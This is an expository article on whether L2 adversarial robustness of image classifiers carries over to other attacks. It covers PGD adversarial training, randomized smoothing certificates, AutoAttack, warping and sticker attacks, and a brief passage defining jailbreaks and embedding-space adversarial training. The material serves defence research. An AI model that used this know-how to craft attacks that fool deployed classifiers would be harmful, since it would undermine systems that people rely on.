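# Whether robustness to L2 perturbations transfers to physical, semantic and jailbreak-style attacks

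## What are L2 robustness and its transfer to other attacks?

An image classifier is L2-robust if changing a picture by less than a set Euclidean distance never changes the label it outputs. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model err, and it is one of the two measures researchers most often use to score defences. Attackers can also put stickers on a road sign, rotate or recolour a photograph, or reword a request until a chatbot complies with something its developers trained it to refuse. Robustness transfers when training a model against one kind of attack also makes it resist another. The usefulness of an L2 score outside the laboratory depends largely on how much L2 robustness transfers to these other attacks.

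CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose an ordinary network correctly labels a photograph of a frog. An attacker then changes every number up or down by about 0.009, a little over two of the 256 brightness levels in an image file, in a pattern computed from the network itself. The frog looks the same to a person, but the network now outputs a different class. In late-2020 tables on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, an undefended network classified 94.78% of test photographs correctly before attacks of this L2 size and 0.00% after them.

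### Norms, budgets and threat models

Write the change as a list of numbers δ = (δ₁, …, δd), one for each entry of the input. Two measures of its size recur:

- L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δd²)
- L-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

Changing one entry of an input by 0.3 and another by 0.4 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 and an L-infinity norm of 0.4. The budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use, and all the perturbed inputs within that budget form a ball around the original.

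The L2 and L-infinity balls have different shapes. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can shift a single colour value by half its range. The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10, 8/255, limits the change in each colour value to about 0.031 but lets all 3,072 values change by that much at once, which gives an L2 norm of 1.74. Neither ball contains the other, so a robustness score is hard to interpret without its norm and budget.

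A threat model specifies what changes an attacker may make, what the attacker knows and what the attacker wants, so a budget is only part of it. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker has only the network's outputs. Some attackers want one particular wrong label, and others will accept any wrong label.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) formally define a model f as robust at an input x that it labels correctly if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε. Researchers can't try every such x′ for a large network, so they attack each test image and report robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. That figure is an upper bound, since a better attack might find a change that theirs missed.

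### Adversarial training

The most common defence is to train on the attacks. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, set out the objective, which for the L2 norm reads:

minimise over θ: the average over training pairs (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss, which is large when the network gives the true label y a low probability. Training uses two nested loops. The inner loop acts as the attacker and searches for the perturbation with the highest loss, and the outer loop adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

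No one knows how to solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Madry and colleagues' 2018 method, still the basis of most adversarial training, approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). In the L2 case it goes like this:

1. Start from a random small change δ inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
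3. Move δ a fixed distance along g/‖g‖₂.
4. If ‖δ‖₂ now exceeds ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂, which pulls it back to the surface of the ball. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, then hand x + δ to the outer loop.

The inner loop increases the loss, despite the method's name. For the L-infinity norm, step 3 uses only the sign of each entry of g, and step 4 clips each entry of δ separately. The outer loop is ordinary training, which adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images with their true labels. With seven inner steps, each update of θ needs about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. Wu and colleagues trained on a face-recognition task with L-infinity budgets and found almost no difference in the result between 7 and 50 inner steps.

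A weak inner loop can produce a model that only looks robust. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found networks that scored better on attacked images than on clean ones. Their attack used the true label to build each change, and the networks had learned regularities in the changes. A stronger inner loop does not fully remove this risk. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a network on handwritten digits against gradient-based attacks in three norms at once: L-infinity, L2 and L1, the sum of the absolute changes. Its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that use no gradients. Training had spoiled the gradients that L1 and L2 attacks follow, but many of the errors remained.

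### Randomized smoothing

Showing that a model cannot fail requires a proof, because an attack can only show that it does fail. Randomized smoothing is the proof method that scales to large networks.

Take any base classifier f. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the input, classify the noisy copy, do this thousands of times with fresh noise, and return the label that wins the vote. Let pA be the probability that f outputs the winning label on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the winner stays the same under every change with an L2 norm up to

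R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. This is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two conversions give 2.33 and −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. No change shorter than that can alter the label, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. If the vote splits 70 to 30 instead, R drops to 0.26.

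A change δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Two Gaussian clouds with nearby centres overlap heavily, so the vote probabilities cannot change much. At worst, the winner's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). Setting these equal and solving for ‖δ‖₂ gives the formula for R. The guarantee takes the form of an L2 ball because the Gaussian cloud has the same spread in every direction.

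We cannot compute pA exactly for a deep network. The usual workaround, described by Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, is to estimate a lower bound on pA by sampling and use one minus that bound for pB, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(lower bound on pA). Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, draw 10,000 noisy copies per image and accept a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. The procedure abstains when the vote is too close. At those settings, even a unanimous vote supports only pA ≥ 0.9993, so no certified radius can exceed about 3.2σ.

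Sun and colleagues report figures that show this ceiling for one smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier at three noise levels. Each entry is the percentage of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the column heading.

| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

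More noise allows certification at larger radii but lowers accuracy at smaller ones. Sun and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by using one smoothed model to choose the noise level σ for each image and a second to classify the image with that σ. The certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. This makes the trade-off more even but does not remove it. Their fine-tuned version certifies 6.7% of images at radius 2.0, more than any model in the table at that radius, but 45.3% at radius 0.5, well below the 57.0% in the top row.

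Xia and colleagues also stress that, for noise of a given overall length, an upper bound on the certified radius falls as 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in the input. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many entries as a CIFAR-10 image, so its bound is one-seventh as large.

### Why L2 became a yardstick, and where the scores stand

Researchers use the L2 norm partly because it is convenient. It is smooth, and projecting a perturbation back onto the L2 ball takes one multiplication. A single number sets the attacker's whole budget, so two laboratories can compare defences without first agreeing on which attacks are fair. Gaussian smoothing also gives proofs of robustness in this norm with little extra work. These conveniences are unrelated to how real attackers behave, although RobustBench's 2020 case for norm-based robustness included resistance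 to unseen kinds of perturbation among its applications.

*RobustBench* (2020), the paper by Croce and colleagues behind the leaderboard, made comparison stricter by adopting a common test called AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks with no parameters for the tester to tune. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists its four members. APGD-CE and APGD-T are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack needs only the model's outputs, so it can check for the spoiled gradients that Tramèr and Boneh ran into.

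*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in July 2026. The best CIFAR-10 model at an L2 budget of 0.5 has 87.28% robust accuracy, up from 80.53% for the leader in late 2020, and 95.51% accuracy on clean images. It is a large network that uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method by Amini and colleagues that modifies the internal activations of an already robust network after training. The twenty models in the L2 track average 76.36% robust accuracy, and their clean accuracy is on average about 3.5 points lower than that of the same or a similar architecture without the defence.

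The leaderboard's best models may not be the best available, because its newest entry dates from 2024. The other three tracks, with 166 models between them, all use L-infinity budgets, and ImageNet has no L2 track. This imbalance is one reason so much of the evidence on transfer concerns L-infinity training, and why it may not carry over to L2 unchanged.

Certified scores are lower on CIFAR-10. In September 2025, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of 500 test images at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0. In their comparison, which uses the same base architecture for every method, a 2019 technique certified 63.4% at 0.5 but only 39.6% at 1.0, so the gains since then have been mostly at larger radii. The gap between 63% and 87% can't be attributed to the need for proof alone, because the networks differ and the 87% network's true robust accuracy could be lower than the attacks tried so far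 have shown.

On ImageNet, the same authors report 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0. They certified only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of four to five points. In December 2025, Sun and colleagues reported 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0 with a different network and method. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 3.0, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, changes each colour value by two brightness levels out of 256. A visible sticker has a norm many times larger.

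### Attacks outside the ball

Physical attacks alter a real object before a camera or other sensor captures it for the model. Wu and colleagues discuss three well-known examples: patterned eyeglass frames that defeat face recognition, stickers that cause a stop sign to be classified as another sign, and a printed patch that causes errors on any object next to it. Like many researchers, they added these to digital images instead of printing them. They note that this makes the attacker somewhat stronger than a real one, who must deal with viewing angles and printer colours.

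A semantic attack changes a meaningful property such as pose, colour or wording. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change thousands of pixel values, but a person can still easily recognise what it shows. Unrestricted attacks have no norm limit and require only that a person would still give the input its true label.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Most jailbreaks are text, so pixel distance doesn't apply to them. But a language model turns each piece of text, or token, into a vector called a token embedding, and researchers can draw an L2 ball around each vector. Continuous adversarial training applies the min-max recipe to perturbations within these balls.

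An attacker needs more access to search all of an embedding ball than all of a pixel ball. Nearly every point in a pixel ball is, after rounding, an image that anyone who can upload a file can submit. Most points in an embedding ball correspond to no text, because the vocabulary is a finite set of vectors. A user who types can reach only those vectors, and feeding in the points between them requires access to the model's internals. A budget of 0.5 around embeddings also has no fixed relation to 0.5 around pixels. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 by convention, but the scale of embedding entries varies between language models, and the budget may apply to each token or to the whole prompt.

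### Four meanings of "transfer"

In much of the security literature, "transfer" means something else again: Kurakin and colleagues use it for adversarial examples built against one model that also fool another. Here the attack changes and the defence stays put. Tramèr and Boneh's notation makes the question precise. Let S be any set of allowed changes, whether a ball or a range of rotations, and define a model's error against S as its average error when the attacker picks the worst change in S for each input. Transfer then concerns what low error against one set implies about error against another. People who claim it can mean any of four things:

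- *Guarantee.* Every change in the new set lies inside the certified ball, so resistance follows by logic. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.005 has an L2 norm of 0.28, which a certified radius of 0.5 covers. Brightening by 0.02 has a norm of 1.11, which it does not.
- *Gain.* Under the new attack, the defended model does better than an undefended one. The gain can be negative: Tramèr and Boneh cite cases in which more robustness to one kind of change brought more vulnerability to another.
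- *Parity.* The model does about as well as one trained on the new attack itself.
- *Correlation.* Across a collection of models, higher L2 scores tend to go with higher scores under the new attack.

These come apart easily. Take five invented classifiers and an invented sticker attack:

| Model | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 | Accuracy under stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 10% |
| L2-trained A | 65% | 34% |
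| L2-trained B | 75% | 31% |
| L2-trained C | 85% | 28% |
| Sticker-trained | 5% | 75% |

Model C shows gain, since it beats the undefended model by 18 points, but it falls 47 points short of parity. It offers no guarantee, because the sticker is far too large for any radius that C could certify. The correlation between L2 robustness and accuracy under stickers depends on which models are included. Among A, B and C it is exactly −1, as each step up in L2 robustness lowers accuracy under stickers, but adding the undefended model changes it to +0.90.

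This table can support either the claim that L2 robustness transfers to stickers or the claim that it doesn't, and the relevant comparison depends on the decision being made. An engineer with an undefended model and no sticker data would care about the gain over that model, and might choose model A. If training on stickers is feasible, the relevant test is parity with sticker training, and all three L2-trained models fall far short of it. Someone choosing among defended models by leaderboard rank needs to know how well L2 robustness correlates with sticker robustness within that group. Here, they would pick C, which is the worst of the three against stickers.

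## What does L2 robustness guarantee about an attack of another kind?

An L2 guarantee depends only on distance, so it covers computed noise, a colour filter, a rotation or a sticker, as long as the altered photograph stays within the certified radius. The proof implies nothing about images even slightly further away, where the model may be accurate or easy to fool.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) state this in general terms in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. For a threat model N, let N(x) be the set of inputs the attacker may substitute for x, and let L_N(f) be the average, over inputs x, of model f's highest loss on N(x). The source, S, is the threat model used in training, and the target, T, is the one the attacker uses. If T(x) lies inside S(x) for every x, the highest loss on T(x) cannot exceed the highest loss on S(x), so L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f).

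The inequality applies to accuracy under the true worst case, but measured robust accuracy covers only the attacks that were tried. A model that scores 87% under AutoAttack may therefore score lower under recolourings that stay inside the same L2 ball. Only a certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same throughout the ball, and that answer may still be wrong.

### What fits inside a budget of 3

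A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 colour values. A certified radius of 3 is hard to reach for images of this size, and Hedayatnia and colleagues reached it for 29% of their ImageNet sample. The table compares that radius with three everyday changes.

| Change | Assumptions | L2 norm | Largest version that fits within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the colour of the whole image by 0.05 | Every value moves by 0.05 and none hits the limits of 0 or 1 | 0.05 × √150,528 ≈ 19.4 | A shift of 0.0077, or two brightness levels out of 256 |
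| Move a vertical edge sideways by one pixel | The edge is perfectly sharp, runs the full height and separates pure black from pure white; one column of 224 pixels changes | √(224 × 3) ≈ 25.9 | An edge three pixels tall |
| Repaint 6.5% of the pixels | All three values of 3,261 pixels swing from one end of the range to the other | √(3,261 × 3) ≈ 98.9 | Three pixels |

The last two norms are high estimates. If the new paint differs from the old by 0.3 per value, which is closer to what a real sticker would do, the norm falls to about 30. An edge with a contrast of 0.2 instead of 1 gives a norm of about 5. Both still exceed the budget, and a real photograph contains many edges, all of which move when the camera does. The repainted area of 6.5% is roughly what a pair of spectacle frames covers in a close-up of a face.

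The same arithmetic converts an L2 budget into an L-infinity budget. Changing every value by c gives an L2 norm of about 388c, so a certified L2 radius of 3 covers every L-infinity attack with a budget up to 0.0077, just under 2/255. The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is four times as large.

Enlarging the L2 ball would not help much. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained and attacked networks on images of this size with L2 budgets from 150 to 4,800 on the 0 to 255 scale (0.59 to 18.8 on the 0 to 1 scale). They chose the top of each range so that attacks would either cut accuracy substantially or confuse people. Even a budget of 18.8 is slightly too small to cover the uniform shift of 0.05, which most people would barely notice. A ball large enough to cover the full repainting would also include pictures of entirely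 different objects, because two photographs whose values typically differ by 0.25 are only 97 apart. No accurate classifier can give all those pictures the same label.

### Why robustness might still extend past the ball

An attack that moves an image outside the certified L2 ball may still fail to fool the model. In randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5, for example, the noisy copies of a 224 by 224 photograph lie about 194 away from the original. The base classifier can still label most of them correctly, yet the finite number of samples limits the certified radius to about 3.2σ, or 1.6. A certificate has to cover the worst direction, and random noise almost never points that way. A rotation has one parameter and a uniform colour shift has three, so whether the model withstands these attacks depends on how it behaves along very few of the 150,528 available directions.

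Researchers have proposed several reasons why L2 training might improve that behaviour. One is that a network trained to give steady outputs inside the ball may also change slowly outside it. Slow change in every direction would only enlarge the L2 ball, though, and the table above shows how much larger it would need to be. A more useful version of the idea is that L2 training makes the network's output change slowly in the particular directions in which rotations, warps or recolourings move an image.

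Another proposal is that adversarial training changes which features the network uses. It penalises reliance on faint patterns that a small perturbation can erase, so the network has to use cues that take a larger change to remove. If people use the same cues, such as the outline of a frog, then an attack that leaves the frog recognisable to them should leave it recognisable to the network too. Ilyas and colleagues found partial support for this in 2019. They altered training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on those images produced some robustness. But they measured it with norm-bounded attacks, so the result doesn't settle what happens when an image is warped.

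Tsipras and colleagues observed in 2019 that the gradients of adversarially trained networks trace visible parts of objects, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. A related argument for transfer is that an attacker who follows the first kind of gradient would have to make changes that a person could see. These gradients may result from the shared features rather than being a separate cause of transfer, and inspecting them does not measure accuracy under another attack.

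Dai and colleagues tested smoothness more directly, by changing it on purpose and then attacking the resulting networks in other ways.

### A bound on the step from source to target

Split the model f into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier g, which turns those numbers into scores for the classes. Dai and colleagues define the variation of h over a threat model N as

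V(h, N) = the average over inputs x of [ the maximum over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

This measures how far apart an attacker can push the features of two permitted versions of the same image. The L2 norm here applies to features, whatever kind of attack N describes. When the target T contains the source S, their theorem states that

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ_g · V(h, T)

The left-hand side is the extra loss when the attacker moves from S to T. On the right, ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and σ_g limits how fast the scores can change with the features.

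The proof takes four steps:

1. The difference between the worst loss over T and the worst loss over S is at most the largest difference in loss between any x₁ in T(x) and any x₂ in S(x).
2. That difference in loss is at most ρ times the distance between the two sets of scores.
3. The distance between the scores is at most σ_g times the distance between the features.
4. Since S lies inside T, both x₁ and x₂ belong to T(x), so the distance between their features is at most the maximum that defines V(h, T).

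A tighter version of the bound, in the paper's appendix, shows more clearly what transfer requires. For each image x₁ that the target attacker can produce, Dai and colleagues measure the distance between its features and the closest features of any image in S(x). They take the largest such distance for each input x, average over inputs, and use the result in place of V(h, T). A warped image may be 26 away from the original in pixel space and still add little to the bound, provided the network's features for it are close to those of some image inside the ball. The tighter bound also falls to zero when S and T are the same, as it should, whereas the variation bound generally does not.

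A defender who doesn't know T can't compute V(h, T). The guarantee therefore rests on the assumption that there is an expansion function s, an increasing function with s(0) = 0 that satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h under consideration. If such a function exists, making the features vary less over the source also lowers the upper bound on the loss over the target, and the defender needs no examples from T.

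The argument depends on the existence of an expansion function, and sometimes there is none. If the source contains only the unaltered image, every feature extractor has zero variation over it, but most have some over any larger target, so no expansion function can relate the two. For linear feature extractors whose greatest and least stretching of the input differ by at most a fixed factor B, Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists between norm balls. From an L2 ball of radius ε₁ to one of radius ε₂, its slope is B × ε₂/ε₁. From an L2 to an L-infinity ball, the slope also grows with the square root of the number of input values. They do not prove this for deep networks, or for warps and stickers, and say it is unclear whether an expansion function exists for neural networks.

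For deep networks, they found a line empirically by measuring variation in 315 saved versions of 15 CIFAR-10 networks and drawing the shallowest line above all the points. With an L2 ball of radius 0.5 as the source and a target that adds an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, the slope was 16.12. A line fitted this way is weak evidence about other networks, but it allows a test of the bound. Their ordinary L2-trained network had a source loss of 0.64 and a source variation of 0.78. For the usual cross-entropy loss, ρ is √2, and σ_g is 1 here because they treat the whole network as h. The predicted ceiling is therefore 0.64 + 1.41 × 16.12 × 0.78, or about 18.4.

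The paper's own figures, computed from unrounded inputs, are these:

| Target attack | L2-trained: predicted loss | L2-trained: measured loss | With low variation: predicted loss | With low variation: measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 18.52 | 2.65 | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| L2, 1.0 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| Warping | 16.51 | 12.26 | 4.88 | 2.10 |

Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30, so an upper bound of 18.52 or 4.88 is too high to be a useful guarantee. In the L2 row, both measured losses exceed their upper bounds, so those bounds can't be valid. The most likely cause is that variation was measured with a gradient search, which can miss the true maximum. The paper acknowledges that the bounds can be loose and may predict unforeseen loss poorly. They are more useful as a reason to try reducing variation than as a guarantee.

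### What lower variation gained

Variation regularisation adds one term to the adversarial training objective. For each training image, a search starts from two random points in the source ball and moves both to maximise the distance between their features. The added term is that distance multiplied by a strength λ, so setting λ = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training. Unlike the ordinary adversarial training loss, this term ignores the image's label and can compare any two points in the ball.

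Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with an L2 budget of 0.5 and repeated each setting three times. The table below shows the average percentage of test images classified correctly. In every column after "L2, 0.5", the attacker may use either that L2 attack or the named one, whichever works. The warping attack displaces pixels, and the recolouring attack changes colours across the image. All the attacks were digital.

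| λ | Clean | L2, 0.5 | L2, 1.0 | L-infinity, 12/255 | Warping | Recolouring | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.3 | 67.2 | 35.4 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 67.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 87.4 | 68.8 | 39.6 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 68.6 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 86.1 | 68.8 | 41.5 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 68.6 | 8.7 |
| 0.75 | 84.5 | 68.0 | 42.1 | 14.6 | 23.2 | 67.8 | 10.7 |
| 1 | 84.7 | 67.4 | 41.1 | 13.6 | 33.7 | 67.3 | 11.6 |

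Across these networks, accuracy under the L2 attack used in training stays between 67.2% and 68.8%, while accuracy under warping rises from 1.2% to 33.7%. So an L2 score does not determine how robust a network is to perturbations outside the L2 ball, even when the architecture, data and training attack are the same.

In the recolouring column, L2 robustness extends to another kind of attack without any regulariser. At λ = 0, adding the recolouring attack to the L2 attack defeats fewer than 0.2% more images, even though a uniform shift of just 0.01 takes a CIFAR-10 image outside an L2 ball of 0.5. But on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet resized to 224 by 224, recolouring lowered the ordinary L2-trained network's accuracy from 85.0% to 72.2%.

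These results support the smoothness explanation, with some reservations. All four parts of AutoAttack gave consistent results on the most heavily regularised network, so it is unlikely that spoiled gradients distorted the L2 and L-infinity columns. AutoAttack doesn't include warping, so the largest gain, against warping, was tested less thoroughly. A network can also lower its variation by scaling down all its scores, which shrinks the penalty without changing any labels. That can't explain the rise in accuracy, but it may explain part of the fall in predicted loss.

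Clean accuracy also fell, by about 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 at λ = 1. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 60.9% to 51.5%, while accuracy under the worst of the attacks rose only from 0.4% to 3.1%. Even on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy against all the attacks together was under 12%.

Defenders can also train against a different kind of perturbation. In 2021, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training on changes that are small in LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features that follows human judgements of similarity more closely than pixel norms do. Dai and colleagues point out that this attack was stronger than the others in that study and contained a large portion of them, so much of the method's success comes from training on a set that already covers many of the changes used to test it. Adding Dai and colleagues' regulariser to this method raised accuracy under the worst of four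 attacks from 2.1% to 24.9% at an LPIPS budget of 0.5, but only from 27.8% to 28.8% at a budget of 1. At the 0.5 budget, it also lowered accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 1.0 from 44.3% to 37.1%.

### When resisting one attack means failing another

Tramèr and Boneh built a toy classification problem in which a feature can be robust to one kind of perturbation but not another, contrary to the assumption behind the argument from shared features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d.

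With α = 2 and d = 200, the strong feature x₀ has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time. Each weak feature has a mean of only ±0.14 and is nearly useless alone, but the sum of all 200 is as reliable as x₀.

An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, about 0.28, can shift every weak feature's mean to that of the opposite class. A classifier that relies on the weak features is then systematically wrong. The same attack moves the mean of x₀ only from 1 to 0.72, so a classifier that uses x₀ alone errs on less than 8% of inputs.

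If the features are arranged in a grid, an attacker can rotate or translate it slightly. In the model, this moves x₀ to one of N positions, with N = 49 for translations of up to three pixels in each direction. The weak features vary so much that one near x₀ will usually have a value typical of the opposite class, and the attacker can move it to the position the classifier uses for x₀. A classifier can avoid this by ignoring all 49 positions and adding up the other 152 weak features. It errs on less than 5% of inputs, but it no longer uses x₀, the one feature that withstood the L-infinity attack.

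A better classifier would not solve this problem. An L-infinity attack on an input labelled +1 leaves a strong feature that indicates +1 and weak features that indicate −1. A spatial attack on an input labelled −1 can produce almost the same pattern, so any classifier that gets one of these inputs right will tend to get the other wrong. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the average error over the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For the numbers above, they estimate a minimum average error of about 42.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

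This depends on strong assumptions. The weak features are independent and interchangeable, so rearranging them destroys no information and cannot be detected. In a photograph, however, neighbouring pixels are correlated, and a translation moves the whole object together. The L-infinity budget is also exactly large enough to reverse the weak features. The authors describe such distributions as much simpler than real data.

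The theorem isn't about L2 perturbations, and its argument does not carry over to small L2 budgets. Shifting all d weak features by 2η has an L2 norm of 2η√d = 2α, which is 4 in the example, while reversing the strong feature x₀ requires a norm of only 2. An L2 attacker with a large enough budget to reverse the weak features can therefore reverse x₀ too, and no classifier is useful against that attacker. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the classifier that ignores the 49 positions errs on about 11% of inputs and is immune to the spatial attack. The one that uses x₀ alone errs on about 16% under L2 and is vulnerable to the spatial attack. In this toy problem, then, the same classifier is more robust to both modest L2 perturbations and the spatial attack.

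Tramèr and Boneh's companion theorem has a similar limit. It shows that L-infinity and L1 robustness exclude each other in the original version of the problem, and it extends to other pairs of norms p and q with 1/p + 1/q = 1, but only for p below 2. The L2 norm pairs with itself, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But Tramèr and Boneh cite earlier work that found a trade-off between L2 and L-infinity robustness for data on two concentric spheres, so L2 isn't exempt from trade-offs in general.

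Trained networks show a much milder conflict between kinds of robustness than the theorem does. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's network trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy under that attack and about 9% under rotations and translations, compared with 5.9% for an undefended network. Training only on rotations and translations gave about 83% under those and 0.0% under L-infinity. Robustness to one attack barely transferred to the other, but training on both gave 65.7% accuracy against an attacker who picks the more damaging of the two for each image. That is about five points below the 71.0% that Tramèr and Boneh calculate as the best possible without a trade-off.

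Training against one attack can still lower accuracy under others. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found that training against strong elastic warps generally raised accuracy under strong warps but lowered it under every other attack they tried, including L2.

A network trained to resist two kinds of attack can still be vulnerable to an attacker who combines them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split the budget between a rotation or translation and L-infinity noise. The accuracy of networks trained on both attacks fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on handwritten digits.

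## How well do L2-trained image models resist other distortions?

Networks trained against L2 perturbations resist most other digital distortions better than undefended networks, but rarely as well as networks trained on the distortion itself. Researchers measure this with attacks that search a bounded set of changes, such as all rotations up to 30 degrees or all the ways to add light snow to a photograph.

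Such an attack has the form x′ = A(x, δ), where A is a procedure that distorts the image x and δ lists its settings, such as how far each pixel moves or how bright each snowflake is. The attacker limits the size of δ and usually runs PGD on it. Because the limit applies to the settings rather than the pixel values, a small δ can produce a large L2 change in the image.

### How ImageNet-UA scores a defence

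Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA to test classifiers on attacks that their developers had not trained against. They adversarially trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using eight attacks at a range of budgets. Every model was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. Three of the attacks limit the L-infinity, L2 or L1 norm of the change in pixels. The other five, all digital, work as follows:

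- *Elastic* gives each pixel the value found a short distance away, with distances that vary smoothly across the image.
- *JPEG* converts the image into the wave patterns that the JPEG file format stores, changes their strengths within an L-infinity limit and converts the result back.
- *Fog* tunes the texture of a simulated fog.
- *Snow* tunes the intensity and direction of simulated snowflakes.
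- *Gabor* overlays striped noise and tunes properties such as its orientation.

Raw accuracies under these attacks are hard to compare, because an elastic budget of 4 and a fog budget of 2,048 have no common unit. Kang and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy by the accuracy that attack-specific training can achieve. For an attack A of size ε, let ATA(A, ε) be the highest accuracy that any model trained on A reached under it. The Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness of a model M, over six sizes ε₁ to ε₆, is

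UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

where Acc(A, ε, M) is M's accuracy under the attack. A score of 100 means parity with attack-specific training. The overall score is the mean over six attacks, leaving out the two norms that developers usually train against:

mUAR = [UAR(L1) + UAR(Elastic) + UAR(JPEG) + UAR(Fog) + UAR(Snow) + UAR(Gabor)] / 6

A model can get a middling UAR for elastic warping while failing almost completely at the larger sizes. At sizes of 0.25, 0.5, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, the best elastic-trained models reached accuracies of 85.9%, 83.2%, 78.1%, 75.6%, 57.0% and 22.5%, which add up to 402.3. A hypothetical model with accuracies of 84%, 80%, 50%, 15%, 3% and 0% has a sum of 232, so its UAR is 100 × 232/402.3, or about 58.

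### L2 training against L-infinity training

Kang and colleagues report these scores for their norm-trained models. Their budgets use the 0 to 255 pixel scale, so their L2 budget of 2,400 is 9.41 on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | UAR(L-infinity) | UAR(L2) | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L2 | 0.59 | 86.6 | 38.0 | 49.4 | 27.1 |
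| L2 | 1.18 | 85.9 | 49.7 | 60.1 | 33.3 |
| L2 | 2.35 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2 | 4.71 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2 | 9.41 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2 | 18.8 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |
| L-infinity | 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
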